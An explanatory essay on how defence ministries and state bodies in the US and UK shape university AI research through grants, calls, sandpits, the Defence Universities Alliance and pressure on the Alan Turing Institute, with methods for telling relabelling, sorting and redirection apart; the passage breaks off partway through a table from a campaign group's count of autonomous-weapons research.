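# How defence and state funding shapes what universities research

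## How defence and state bodies take part in university research

Governments fund much of the research at universities, and some of that money comes from bodies with their own practical work to do, such as defence ministries, military laboratories and other state institutes. Some of these bodies run grant programmes. Others contribute money to programmes run by civilian research councils, or lend data and staff to projects that someone else funds. People disagree about how this affects what academics study. These funders may draw academics towards their own questions, or they may pay people who would have asked those questions anyway, in which case the money changes little except the relative size of laboratories. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test because the same methods can be used in hospitals, warehouses or targeting systems.

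The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Most of that money goes to later-stage work, especially upgrading equipment that the forces already have or are about to buy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* lists $2.6 billion for basic research and $7.6 billion for applied research in 2024, out of a total of $148 billion. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting basic research to $2.1 billion. These sums are small for a military budget but can be large for a university. Carnegie Mellon University got 42% of its research funding from the DoD, according to *Basic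 Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024).

### Forms of partnership

In the simplest arrangement, the defence body pays for everything and runs the competition itself. One example is the Department of Defense's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which began in 1985 and in which the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force pay teams of university scientists. Its call for proposals (Department of Defense, 2025) offered about $170 million over five years for work on 22 topics, including fungal networks, materials for hypersonic flight and "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI".

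A co-funder pays part of the cost of a scheme that another funder runs. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, has done this with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian body. A co-funder's share of the cost does not show how much say it has in the scheme, since a ministry that pays a tenth might choose all of the topics or none of them.

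UKRI's *Roles in funding applications*, the current guidance from the umbrella body for the British research councils, defines a project partner as an outside person or organisation that contributes cash or something in kind. Government organisations qualify. Partners do not normally take money from the grant, apart from minor costs such as travel, whereas a subcontractor is paid by the university for a specific piece of work. According to EPSRC's *Project partners letter of support*, contributions in kind include staff time, access to equipment, data, software and materials, and each needs a value in pounds. The partner must also explain in writing how the work is valuable to it. *Collaborations*, the guidance from the biological sciences council, BBSRC, has the same rule. A grant record that names a military laboratory as a partner therefore shows that the laboratory saw some use in the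 project and promised to contribute to it, but not whether the laboratory came up with the project or would have missed it had it not gone ahead.

A defence body can also sponsor a doctoral student by paying some or all of the stipend and fees, and it may agree the thesis topic with the supervisor before any student applies. Students arrive without a research agenda (the set of questions that a researcher, field or country chooses to work on), so the sponsor may help to form their first one.

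A defence or state body may also take part without providing money, by supplying data or a problem to study. A navy, for example, has sonar recordings that no university could collect, and a researcher who wants to use them will probably end up working on something the navy cares about.

### Grants and contracts

The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires American agencies to choose a legal instrument according to the purpose of the agreement. An agency uses a procurement contract when it is mainly buying property or services for the government's own benefit or use. It uses a grant when it is mainly supporting a public purpose that Congress has authorised and does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work. It uses a cooperative agreement when it is mainly supporting such a purpose but does expect to be substantially involved.

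Under a contract, a university must deliver what it has sold. A MURI grant does not require it to deliver software, prototypes or other hardware. The Department of Defense receives research and reports, and gets to know the researchers.

### Basic, applied and dual-use research

The DoD sorts its research and development money into eight budget codes, from 6.1 to 6.8, with basic research under 6.1 and applied research under 6.2. The National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) reprints the official definitions. Basic research is study that aims at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The definition also ties this study to fields "related to long-term national security needs", so the department has a reason for picking the field even when the researcher has no product in mind.

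Applied research studies how to meet "a recognized and specific need". It can lead to useful materials, devices or methods, but it does not include developing a particular military system. For example, working out how much altering a few pixels of an image can change a neural network's output would be basic research (6.1), while using that result to make a drone's camera harder to fool with camouflage would be applied research (6.2).

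Much work falls between basic and applied research. According to *Applied research* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applied research "may not be fully distinguishable from the related basic research". Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" lets academics avoid thinking about military uses that the funder has in mind from the start.

Dual-use knowledge or technology serves both civilian and military purposes, and it can come from either basic or applied research. For example, software that finds small objects in satellite images can find both fishing boats and missile launchers. If the project's title mentions neither, readers can learn very little from it about who wants the software.

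### Where a funder can affect the topic

Defence and state bodies have their earliest chance to influence research, and probably their best, through the funding call, a published invitation to propose research on stated topics (a "solicitation" in American documents). Officials chose the 22 MURI topics before any academic applied, so researchers with ideas outside those topics had to look for money elsewhere. Applicants have more freedom within a topic, because the Department of Defense describes its topic descriptions as a frame of reference and invites other approaches. Researchers' existing work can also influence a call, since the officials who write it can read the same journals.

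Funders also decide who may apply. Only US universities can receive MURI money; companies, foreign institutions and most of the government's own laboratories may take part, but only with other funding. A newer call, the Department of War's *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026), is open only to those colleges and to tribal colleges. Such rules can affect which topics are studied without naming any, because different institutions employ different specialists.

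MURI applicants may first send the Department of Defense (DoD) a "white paper", an outline of up to four pages that covers, among other things, the work's potential impact on DoD capabilities. The department does not require the outline but strongly recommends it. The Research Topic Chief, the official in charge of the topic, replies with encouragement or discouragement and occasionally suggests a different team. The department keeps outlines confidential, so projects dropped at this stage do not appear in the public list of grants.

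Full proposals are judged partly on their relevance to defence. MURI lists "Potential DoD relevance and contribution to the DoD mission" as a criterion alongside scientific merit, and although outside experts may advise, only government staff decide. In its 2026 call, the Department of War gives relevance and scientific merit equal weight. The call also applies an executive order of August 2025, which requires a senior appointee, here the Assistant Secretary of War for Science and Technology, to review awards and use independent judgment, while peer review remains advisory. Awards must also, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

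Funders can steer research both before and after they award a grant. This is somewhat at odds with the legal definition of a grant, which excludes substantial involvement by the agency. The Department of Defense credits MURI's success to its programme officers' "close management" and "active role in providing research guidance". These officers typically meet each team in person twice a year and hold further calls in between. Before the award, officials can also offer to fund only part of a proposal and agree the changes with the lead researcher.

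The prospect of renewal gives funders some influence over the research. A typical MURI grant has a three-year base worth $4.5 million and a two-year option worth another $3 million, and periodic reviews help to decide which projects continue. A researcher who wants funding for years four and five has reason to keep the programme officer interested. The Department of War call provides little or none of this influence because it commits the full sum for four years and rules out applications for renewal. However, the executive order requires a yearly check that awards still fit the agency's priorities.

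The Department of Defense does not restrict the reporting of unclassified "fundamental" research unless a law, regulation or executive order requires it. This category includes all basic research (6.1), but applied research (6.2) only when a university does it on campus. In rare cases, campus applied research is also excluded because it would probably reveal the performance of military systems. The department normally funds work outside this category by contract, and may want to review the results before they are published. Researchers who need publications to get promoted may avoid such work, so the prospect of review can affect which topics they choose.

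A project partner on an ordinary British grant has few of these powers. It does not normally write the research council's call for proposals or choose which ones to fund. It can influence the research before the award, when applicants shape their proposals to secure its letter of support, and afterwards, by supplying or withholding data and staff time.

### Relabelling, sorting and redirection

There are at least three ways that research in a field could start to look more military after defence money arrives, and they have very different implications.

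Relabelling means describing research in the funder's words without changing the work. American application forms make some relabelling almost inevitable. Every MURI applicant must state the project's "impact on DoD capabilities" in an abstract that the Department of Defense publishes if the project wins, so the abstracts of winning projects will mention military benefits whatever the research involves. Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to defence. The Department of War's 2026 call lists "any references to" climate change, environment, diversity and related terms among the things it will not fund. An applicant might respond by removing those terms without changing the study.

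Sorting happens when a funder gives money to people who already do the research it wants. Redirection, where a researcher takes up a different question because of the funder, is the stronger claim.

These are hard to tell apart from the outside. In an invented example, a country's research council funds 100 AI projects in 2020 and another 100 in 2025. Ten of the 2020 projects have a defence partner, compared with 30 of the 2025 projects. Military involvement has tripled by this count, but any of the following would produce the same figures.

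| Explanation | Who leads the 20 extra defence projects | What they study in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | People who also held grants in 2020 | Their old question, with a defence partner and new wording |
| Sorting | Newcomers to the council's grants who already did defence-related work | Their old question, now with the council's money |
| Redirection | People who also held grants in 2020 | A new question, which they took up because of the defence partner |

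Sorting, in which funders choose among projects that researchers already want to do, has a larger effect than is usually recognised. No researcher changes direction, but the funder's choices might displace 20 other projects, perhaps on medical imaging or translation. If the leaders of those projects cannot find money elsewhere, the country's research agenda shifts.

A real rise would probably be a mixture of sorting, relabelling and new research questions, which the right data can separate. The first step is to follow the same researchers over time. For example, 7 of the 20 extra projects might belong to newcomers whose earlier papers, funded by someone else, already dealt with the same questions, which makes them cases of sorting. The other 13 might belong to people who held grants in both years and whose abstracts all sound more military in 2025. A study of abstracts alone would count 13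 changes of direction. The full texts, with their methods, data and experiments, might show that 8 of these projects are the same work as in 2020, relabelled, and that 5 address a new question.

Even those 5 might have switched without the partner, because a war or a technical advance had made the question interesting to everyone. Accounting for this requires a comparison group, say 100 projects in a similar field where no defence body offered anything. If 2 researchers there made the same kind of switch, the best estimate is that the partner redirected 3 projects in 100 (5 minus 2). This assumes that the two fields would otherwise have changed in the same way, and with numbers this small the estimate could easily be off by a project or two. The method does not work for doctoral students, who have no earlier papers to compare.

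Few countries publish records good enough to trace the whole influence of defence and state funding on research, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source. Official statements of aim show what a government hoped to get from universities. Grant records show which bodies paid for research or were named as supporters, and how often, but seldom why. Funding calls show what a funder asked for, whether or not anyone supplied it. The text of funded projects shows what researchers promised to do, and full texts can show whether their methods changed along with their vocabulary. Archives show what officials and scientists wanted from each other at the time. Natural experiments, in which an outside event raises or cuts funding for only some researchers, come closest to showing cause. National limits on military research, including the civil clauses by which some universities commit to peaceful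 work, show what academics do when defence money is scarce or awkward to accept.

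## What governments say they want from universities

In April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence invited universities to join a new body, the Defence Universities Alliance. According to the ministry's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the alliance will help to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". It will also promote defence to students and bring universities into the "defence industrial base", which usually means the companies that equip the armed forces. The ministry's *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance* presents the alliance as part of a wider policy of turning "society and institutions" towards defence, set out in the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 and the Defence Industrial Strategy. The policy also covers banks, trade bodies and schools.

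Taken literally, the ministry wants universities, rather than individual researchers, to turn towards defence. A university can do this without any of its researchers changing topic, for example by hiring people who already work on military problems.

### What the alliance's members promise

Each member of the Defence Universities Alliance signs the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026). The main research commitment is to "actively growing research and development activity and capacity" in fields relevant to defence and national security, in support of defence aims. The charter sets no target or deadline and does not define a relevant field, so it would be hard to show that a member had broken this commitment.

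Members also promise to meet a minimum standard for protecting research from hostile states, and then to work towards being a model for other universities. They also promise to uphold the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, an existing British agreement on good research practice.

Much of the charter is about students and publicity. Members agree to publicise their defence-related research and "the importance of supporting Defence and National Security outcomes". They also agree to let defence companies and the armed forces attend careers events, to help provide relevant courses, and to support the training of people who already work in the sector. But the ministry says defence jobs are to appear within "a balanced portfolio of impartial careers guidance".

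The charter mentions academic freedom once, in a clause requiring members to resist foreign attempts to undermine their autonomy or the academic freedom of staff, students and visiting speakers. No clause covers pressure from the ministry itself, or from a university that wants to please it.

A member can leave at any time without penalty. The ministry can end a membership over national security or "behaviours against the aims of the DUA". It does not define these behaviours, so a cautious vice-chancellor might read the phrase more broadly than the ministry intends.

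### What the ministry offers in return

The Ministry of Defence offers members strategic direction on what it needs, closer links to industry, help with research security, and better access to its chief scientific adviser, senior civil servants and ministers. It also offers them a chance to "shape and influence Defence's strategic direction" on research, innovation and skills.

This last offer makes the ministry's influence harder to measure later. Suppose a university with a large robotics laboratory persuades officials that the army needs more robots, and the ministry then lists robotics as a priority. The university's research will closely match the ministry's priorities, even though the university influenced the ministry rather than the other way round.

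The ministry has kept the stronger position in the alliance's early management. Its chief scientific adviser and its director of growth and missions initially chair the alliance jointly, and the ministry provides the secretariat. Senior people from the member universities sit on a steering committee. Universities UK, which represents British universities generally, has a seat on the committee on behalf of those outside the alliance.

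### How the ministry chose the members

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026) describes a two-stage test. To pass the first stage, a university needed an existing relationship with the defence sector and had to have signed the Armed Forces Covenant, a pledge of fair treatment for service personnel, veterans and their families. It also had to intend to sign the charter, and either meet the security baseline or have a credible plan to meet it within six months.

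Officials then scored three parts of the application, each worth a third of the total: research and development; skills, training and careers; and promotion and collaboration. Universities could earn marks for the defence work they already did, for planning to do more, and for committing to be more public about it. The selection panel also considered national ratings of research and teaching, and wanted to choose members from across the UK.

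This is sorting at the level of whole universities, because the ministry picked the alliance's members partly for the defence research they were doing in 2026. If members do more defence research than other universities in 2030, that alone will be weak evidence that the alliance caused the difference.

The ministry planned for up to 20 founding members but took 35, from almost 100 applicants. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, launched the Defence Universities Alliance at the University of Manchester on 13 July 2026, as Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026) reported. The Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026) lists all 35, but the University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* and the University of Manchester's *University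 chosen as a founding member of new Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) give the number as 34. Both may count King's College London and Cranfield University, which have announced a merger, as one institution.

Five universities in the research-intensive Russell Group, including Cambridge, the London School of Economics and Imperial College London, are not members of the Defence Universities Alliance. Carrillo (2026) reports that the ministry rejected Imperial's application, in *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why*, an article in the college's student newspaper. The membership list therefore doesn't reliably show which universities object to military work.

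### The money around the alliance

Membership of the alliance comes with no money. The Ministry of Defence does not currently intend it to be a main route for research or skills funding, but mentions possible "dedicated exclusive, or advantaged, funding opportunities" for members later. A university might reasonably join now in case that happens.

Universities had a small financial reason to show interest even before applications opened. They could send the ministry a letter of intent to join, and the ministry says the letter was "of benefit" in a separate competition for teaching money, as a sign of commitment to defence.

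That competition distributed £80 million, the largest part of a £182 million government package for defence skills. It was run by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, whose *Defence-related skills funding competition* lists 24 winners from 112 bids that together requested £384 million. The regulator allocated £50 million for student places in computing and engineering, at £7,000 a place, and £30 million for buildings and equipment. Universities had to explain how the courses were relevant to defence careers. The UK government expects almost 2,500 new places over five years, and new degrees in subjects such as autonomous systems, according to its *24 universities and colleges awarded investment to boost student places and strengthen*.

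Thirteen of the 24 winners later became founding members of the alliance, and they received about £57.5 million of the £80 million. Universities with large engineering departments and good links to defence companies would tend to do well in both competitions, so the overlap does not show that they won because they wanted to join. The University of Southampton got the second-largest award, £6.7 million, but is not a member.

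None of this is research money, but it could still affect research. A department that takes on more cyber security students will probably need more lecturers in the subject, and in most universities those lecturers also do research. The effect would be slow and would not appear in records of defence research grants.

### Defence aims in the civilian research budget

In the charter, the Ministry of Defence writes that it is working with UKRI and the science ministry "to ensure UKRI funding provides greater support to Defence aims and objectives". This may matter more to academics than the alliance itself, because it would affect universities that never joined.

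The Ministry of Defence's research budget is smaller than UKRI's and goes mainly to companies. The ministry spent £3.1 billion on research and development in 2024/25, according to *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*, a research briefing reproduced by Wired-Gov. UKRI has £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026, or more than £9 billion a year, and universities receive a large majority of it. Even a small shift in UKRI's priorities could therefore affect more academics than a new programme at the ministry.

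So far the explicit shift towards defence is small. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets aside £555 million for defence and national security over the four years, about 1.4% of the total. Of this, £391 million is for research on government priorities and £164 million is for supporting companies. By comparison, AI gets £1,584 million and life sciences £1,508 million. The annual defence allocation falls slightly, from £147 million in the first year to £138 million in the last. UKRI has reorganised its budget and warns against comparing the new figures with old ones, so we cannot tell whether even the first year's allocation is an increase.

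The defence line also leaves out some spending that is relevant to defence. UKRI notes, for example, that its spending on quantum technology will have uses in defence. If a research council began to favour defence applications in an ordinary AI funding call, the change would appear only in the text of the call, not in the budget.

In *National security and defence research*, last updated in May 2026, UKRI supports the right of university researchers to decide whether to do defence work and states that neither choice should be "penalised or prevented by institutional policy or actions". The policy protects academics who refuse military projects as well as those who want to do them at universities that would rather not have any. The second protection is in tension with civil clauses.

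The policy does not guarantee funding for research outside defence. A medical imaging specialist is free to decline defence work, but may find that fewer funding calls cover medical imaging.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The government has been more forceful with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to its leaders, telling them to refocus on defence and security. Kyle also suggested a change of leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

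In his letter, quoted in Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that "its current reliance on public funding" made it imperative to get good value from it. He also wrote that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do.

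Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the Alan Turing Institute's funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). In August the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Douglas Gurr, agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, meaning technology the UK can use without depending on other countries. They called this "our duty" at a time of national need, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*.

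Innes and Kyle both left their posts in September, but the institute looked likely to continue on the same course, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In October it announced a new research programme, whose main subjects still included health and the environment alongside defence and national security (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*).

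Computer Weekly reports that the institute also closed, spun out or completed 78 projects because they did not fit the new direction. This is the clearest sign of an effect on research in any of the British cases here, but the figure does not show how much research the change stopped or redirected. A completed project might have ended that autumn anyway, and a spun-out project may continue elsewhere with the same people. Measuring the effect would require the list of projects and a record of what their researchers did next.

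UKRI then reviewed the institute. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (April 2026) reports that the review found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged the institute's value for money and "overall strategic alignment" to be "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel wanted a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core", better governance and the return of external scientific advice. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine.

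Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) describes a review that found the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money by the end of November. In about sixteen months, a minister's letter had led to a new programme and a smaller set of projects, and UKRI's reviewers had endorsed the new mission. The government could not do this as easily to a university, which can also draw on student fees and many other funders.

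### Other governments

The US Department of Defense states its aims mostly as a list of technologies. In November 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cut the department's "critical technology areas" from 14 to six. The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy (lasers and similar weapons produced in quantity) and scaled hypersonics.

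These priorities apply to the whole department, and universities encounter them mainly through funding calls. The shorter list and the administration's proposed cut to basic research both suggest that the department wants more technology it can use soon and less open-ended study.

The Netherlands and Australia have also made formal arrangements. Dutch universities signed a letter of intent with their defence ministry in September 2026, after talks about academic freedom. Australia's first Defence Research Centre dates from August 2026.

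The British arrangements differ a good deal from one another, and from an American research grant such as those of the MURI programme.

| Arrangement | Money | What the institution must do | Safeguards for academic freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Defence Universities Alliance | None at present; funding for members possible later | Grow defence research, publicise it and promote defence careers | Members may leave; research integrity concordat; clause on foreign interference |
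| UK: defence skills competition | £80 million for 24 institutions | Add places on computing and engineering courses relevant to defence | None specific to research, since the money is for teaching |
| UK: UKRI's defence and national security budget | £555 million over four years | Depends on the programme | UKRI supports researchers' right to take part or refuse |
| UK: Alan Turing Institute | Existing public funding | Put resilience, security and defence at the core of its mission | Minister acknowledged its independence; review asked for external scientific advice |
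| US: MURI grants | About $170 million over five years in the 2025 call | Study the proposed question within a topic that officials chose, and report results | Normally no limits on reporting unclassified fundamental research |

American academics accept a MURI topic only if they apply for the money. A British vice-chancellor who signs the alliance's charter makes a promise on behalf of a whole university, including staff who will never apply to the Ministry of Defence. But the American grant binds its recipients more tightly, because officials review the work and decide whether to extend the funding.

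### Objections and replies

Campaigners began organising against the alliance soon after the ministry invited applications. The Stop the War Coalition's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance* objects to the promise to grow defence research. World BEYOND War's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance as a Threat to Academic Freedom* argues that the alliance would turn universities away from the public good and towards weapons development and "state militarisation". In October, Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance* was still calling on universities to resist.

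*Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that University and College Union branches at Cardiff and Swansea, the alliance's two Welsh members, passed motions against membership.

Meghan Udale, a doctoral student at Newcastle University, described the dispute in *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Campaigners fear that expertise will move away from climate, healthcare and social justice. They want universities to publish the minutes of their decisions to join the alliance and to confirm whether they consulted staff and students. Udale thinks some of the concern is justified, and also worries that large defence contractors could end up with the intellectual property and graduates that public money had paid for.

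The universities mostly reply that they already do this work and will keep their principles while doing it. Oxford says academic freedom, research integrity and ethical governance will guide its participation. *King's joins Defence Universities Alliance*, from King's College London, mentions peacebuilding, diplomacy and conflict prevention among the university's contributions. Duncan Ivison, the vice-chancellor of Manchester, is more direct about the purpose and expects members to "better align with government and industry".

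These replies are a fairly convincing answer to the charge that universities will force academics into military research, since neither the charter nor UKRI's policy requires anyone to take a defence project. The replies do much less to address the fear about climate and healthcare research. If a university expands defence research as promised while its total budget stays the same, something else has to shrink, even if every researcher remains free to refuse defence work. Oxford's announcement also does not mention consultation.

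Universities could keep the promise without starting any new projects by relabelling existing research as defence research. Oxford's list of research relevant to defence and national security includes pandemic preparedness, energy systems, climate adaptation, law and ethics. All of these can matter to a country's security, but a university could report a growing defence portfolio just by counting them. The total may include some of the climate research that campaigners want to protect.

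The official documents therefore show what the ministry wants and what universities have agreed to attempt, but not whether anyone's research will change. The alliance's selection process might eventually help answer that question. Applicants had to send the ministry a detailed breakdown of their defence research, covering up to the previous three years, and the ministry rejected about 60 applicants. If it released the breakdowns and the applicants' scores, researchers could compare universities that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed, and see whether their research diverged after 2026. They would have to make the comparison fairly soon, because the ministry intends to let more universities apply in the alliance's second year.

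## What British and American grant records show

If the members of the Defence Universities Alliance keep their promise to grow defence research, some of the growth should appear in public grant records. In Britain, readers can look up individual projects in Gateway to Research, a free online database run by UKRI. It lists the funder, value, lead institution, abstract and any partners for each project that UKRI's councils support. In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) collects totals by asking universities every year how much they spent on research and which federal agency paid.

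Civilian British grant records usually give only a defence partner's name, in a list that may also include a hospital or a car maker. If Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, is on the list, only other documents can show whether Dstl suggested the topic. Several such documents exist for a project called AiTASHA.

### AiTASHA and the sandpit

AiTASHA (AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis) is a two-year, £1.25 million project to build AI that helps intelligence analysts decide what to look at, according to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. An analyst with 500 satellite images and time to study 50 might use it to choose which 50, or to decide whether another drone flight would be worth the risk. Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute leads the project, and the universities of Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and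 Cardiff take part.

The project came out of a "sandpit", a method that the civilian research council EPSRC uses to get researchers from different fields to invent projects together. They spend several days with each other and with people who have a problem to solve, and reviewers decide at the event which ideas to recommend for funding. Applications for UKRI's *Sandpit* call on AI decision support were due by October 2024, and the event was scheduled for five days in January 2025. Dstl says 60 people attended, including academics, scientists from Dstl and other parts of government, and "problem-owners" from defence and national security.

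Officials and EPSRC chose the theme before they invited any academics. EPSRC issued the call with the National Security Technology and Innovation Exchange (NSTIx), a government partnership that coordinates science for national security. The call was for AI that supports decisions, and its examples included a commander assessing a battlefield and analysts searching radio signals for threats. Dstl had already published a guide to the subject, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023).

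The sandpit's director, its mentors and UKRI staff then chose the participants, mainly for their expertise, inventiveness and ability to work with other disciplines and with non-academics. Everyone also had to pass security checks. Applicants did not need experience of defence, and one aim was to produce projects that "can be led by researchers who have not worked in this sector before".

At the event, government users of technology presented scenarios, and the academics built projects around them. The director and mentors helped define the problems and also acted as the independent reviewers. Officials could not receive research money and did not review the projects, but they still had some influence because projects were judged partly on their "clear relevance" to officials' needs.

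The successful teams then wrote full applications, which the director and mentors checked against what the teams had presented. This would have made it hard for a team to win with a defence project and then go back to an older idea. UKRI had expected to fund three projects with up to £3 million, but according to Dstl only two succeeded.

| Step | Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Call, 2024 | EPSRC, with NSTIx and other government partners | The theme: AI to support decisions in defence and national security |
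| Selection of participants | Director, mentors and UKRI staff, subject to security checks | Which people and disciplines would be in the room |
| Scenarios, January 2025 | Government users of technology | Which practical problems the academics heard about |
| Project ideas | Academics, with help from mentors and officials | The specific question and the methods |
| Recommendation | Director and mentors | Which ideas could go forward |
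| Full application, 2025 | Academics, with a check by the director and mentors | The detailed plan of work |

So officials at the sandpit chose the general area and supplied the problems, while the academics had a good deal of freedom over how to tackle them. In an ordinary EPSRC grant, the academic usually chooses the question as well as the method. The sandpit is probably closer to the American MURI programme, except that in Britain the officials are present while the academics come up with their ideas.

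It is harder to say whether AiTASHA redirected anyone. The sandpit was designed to bring in newcomers, and UKRI hoped that participants would "form longer term collaborations" with the defence and security sectors. If it worked as intended, some participants took up questions they would not otherwise have met. But at least one of the universities, Southampton, had already worked on much the same subject. *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligence Analysis* describes its 2017 project, which Dstl paid for. If the people who worked on that project are also working on AiTASHA, the new funding looks more like it selected researchers who were already interested in the subject. Their publication lists would settle this fairly quickly.

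The sandpit took place about six months before the science secretary's letter demanding that the Alan Turing Institute refocus on defence, so the institute's role was not a result of that demand.

Public announcements of AiTASHA make it look more civilian than it is. The University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* names EPSRC as the funder and mentions government "defence and national security partners" without identifying them. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) also names EPSRC as the funder. But Defence Online (2026), a trade site, presents AiTASHA as a main outcome of Dstl's partnership with EPSRC. A count of defence research based on Ministry of Defence grants would miss the project.

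The reported sums also differ. Warwick's figure is £1 million, Cardiff's is £1.2 million and Dstl's is £1.25 million. UKRI pays 80% of a project's full economic cost (the direct costs plus a share of overheads such as buildings). Since 80% of £1.25 million is £1 million, Warwick may be reporting the grant and Dstl the whole cost. If so, the institutions are paying about £250,000 towards research on intelligence analysis.

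Some of the grant's conditions are unusual for a civilian research council, and they would not be visible from the title and abstract. Staff recruited to the projects must pass security checks, which may narrow the choice of doctoral graduates. EPSRC shares the funded applications with NSTIx and relevant government partners. Researchers may publish, but only as the partners have set out in a collaboration agreement.

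### Other schemes that Dstl and EPSRC share

EPSRC has held several sandpits on defence subjects. UKRI's *Sandpit* calls included one offering up to £3 million for work on the trustworthiness of autonomous robots, one on novel computing that sought small, light machines that use little power, and one on novel sensing, also for defence and security uses. In November 2025 EPSRC, Dstl and another research council, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, opened a £1.375 million competition on reservoir computing, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Reservoir Computing Sandpit*. Reservoir computing feeds a signal through a fixed, complicated network and trains only the final layer that reads the result, which can make it fast and cheap to run.

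The AI, robotics and reservoir computing sandpits together offered at most £7.4 million, less than a thousandth of what UKRI spends in a year. They could still have a large influence on a small specialism. Perhaps only a few dozen people in Britain work on reservoir computing, and a competition of this size gives them a strong reason to think about defence.

Dstl lists four other kinds of scheme in which it has invested jointly with EPSRC:

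- Ministry of Defence centres for doctoral training, which teach groups of doctoral students in one subject;
- "Dstl allocated" doctoral landscape awards, a form of funding for doctoral students at universities;
- AI and quantum hubs, which are large research centres that several universities share;
- Future Compute, on new kinds of computing.

Dstl lists the schemes it co-funds but not the amounts, so the list does not show what share of each scheme it pays for. It says the purpose is to provide "a future pipeline of highly qualified staff for priority defence areas". By that standard, a doctoral centre could succeed even if its students' research was of no use to the ministry, as long as they later took jobs in defence. Such a centre might also affect research for longer than a sandpit grant does, because doctoral students often keep working on the subject in which they trained.

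### State funders outside the Ministry of Defence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds academics. It belongs to the science department rather than the Ministry of Defence. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), from when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes a scheme that it ran jointly with EPSRC. The scheme covered "systemic" safety, or how the institutions and infrastructure that use AI can cope with it, rather than how to build a safer model. Possible settings would be hospitals, banks and elections.

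EPSRC and AISI divided the responsibilities, with AISI monitoring and evaluating the projects. The scheme has a second phase of funding, which may give AISI the same kind of influence that the prospect of renewal gives MURI officials.

If a computer scientist gave up work on image recognition to study how hospitals depend on AI because AISI was offering money for it, that would be a clear case of redirection. Many people who would object to the same move towards missile guidance would welcome this one. Their reactions would differ because of which research they consider valuable, but the method for detecting redirection is the same in both cases.

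The Government Office for Science offers UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowships to people who have recently finished their doctorates. These researchers are often choosing their own research question, rather than their supervisor's, for the first time. The Royal Academy of Engineering sends applicants for 2026 a list of research topics along with the rules.

### A campaign group's count of British projects

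*Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), the best-known British attempt to count such research, found 65 research programmes whose results might end up in autonomous weapons or help others to develop them. It defined autonomous weapons as those that, once switched on, find and attack a target by matching sensor data to a profile, with no human intervention. Griffiths and colleagues wrote the study for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which is hosted by the United Nations Association–UK and wants a treaty to restrict such weapons.

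The 65 programmes were at 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute. The campaign had picked these institutions for their relevant expertise and their links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies. Student fellows searched the institutions' public web pages between July 2021 and March 2022 and interviewed some researchers and university representatives. The authors then gave each project one of four ratings.

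| Rating | Main criteria | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | Meant to contribute to weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming; could make weapons more automated; paid for by a Ministry of Defence agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy | Improving sensors for a multinational defence contractor |
| Medium risk | Dual-use work in robotics, computing, sensors or a similar field | Software for self-driving vehicles |
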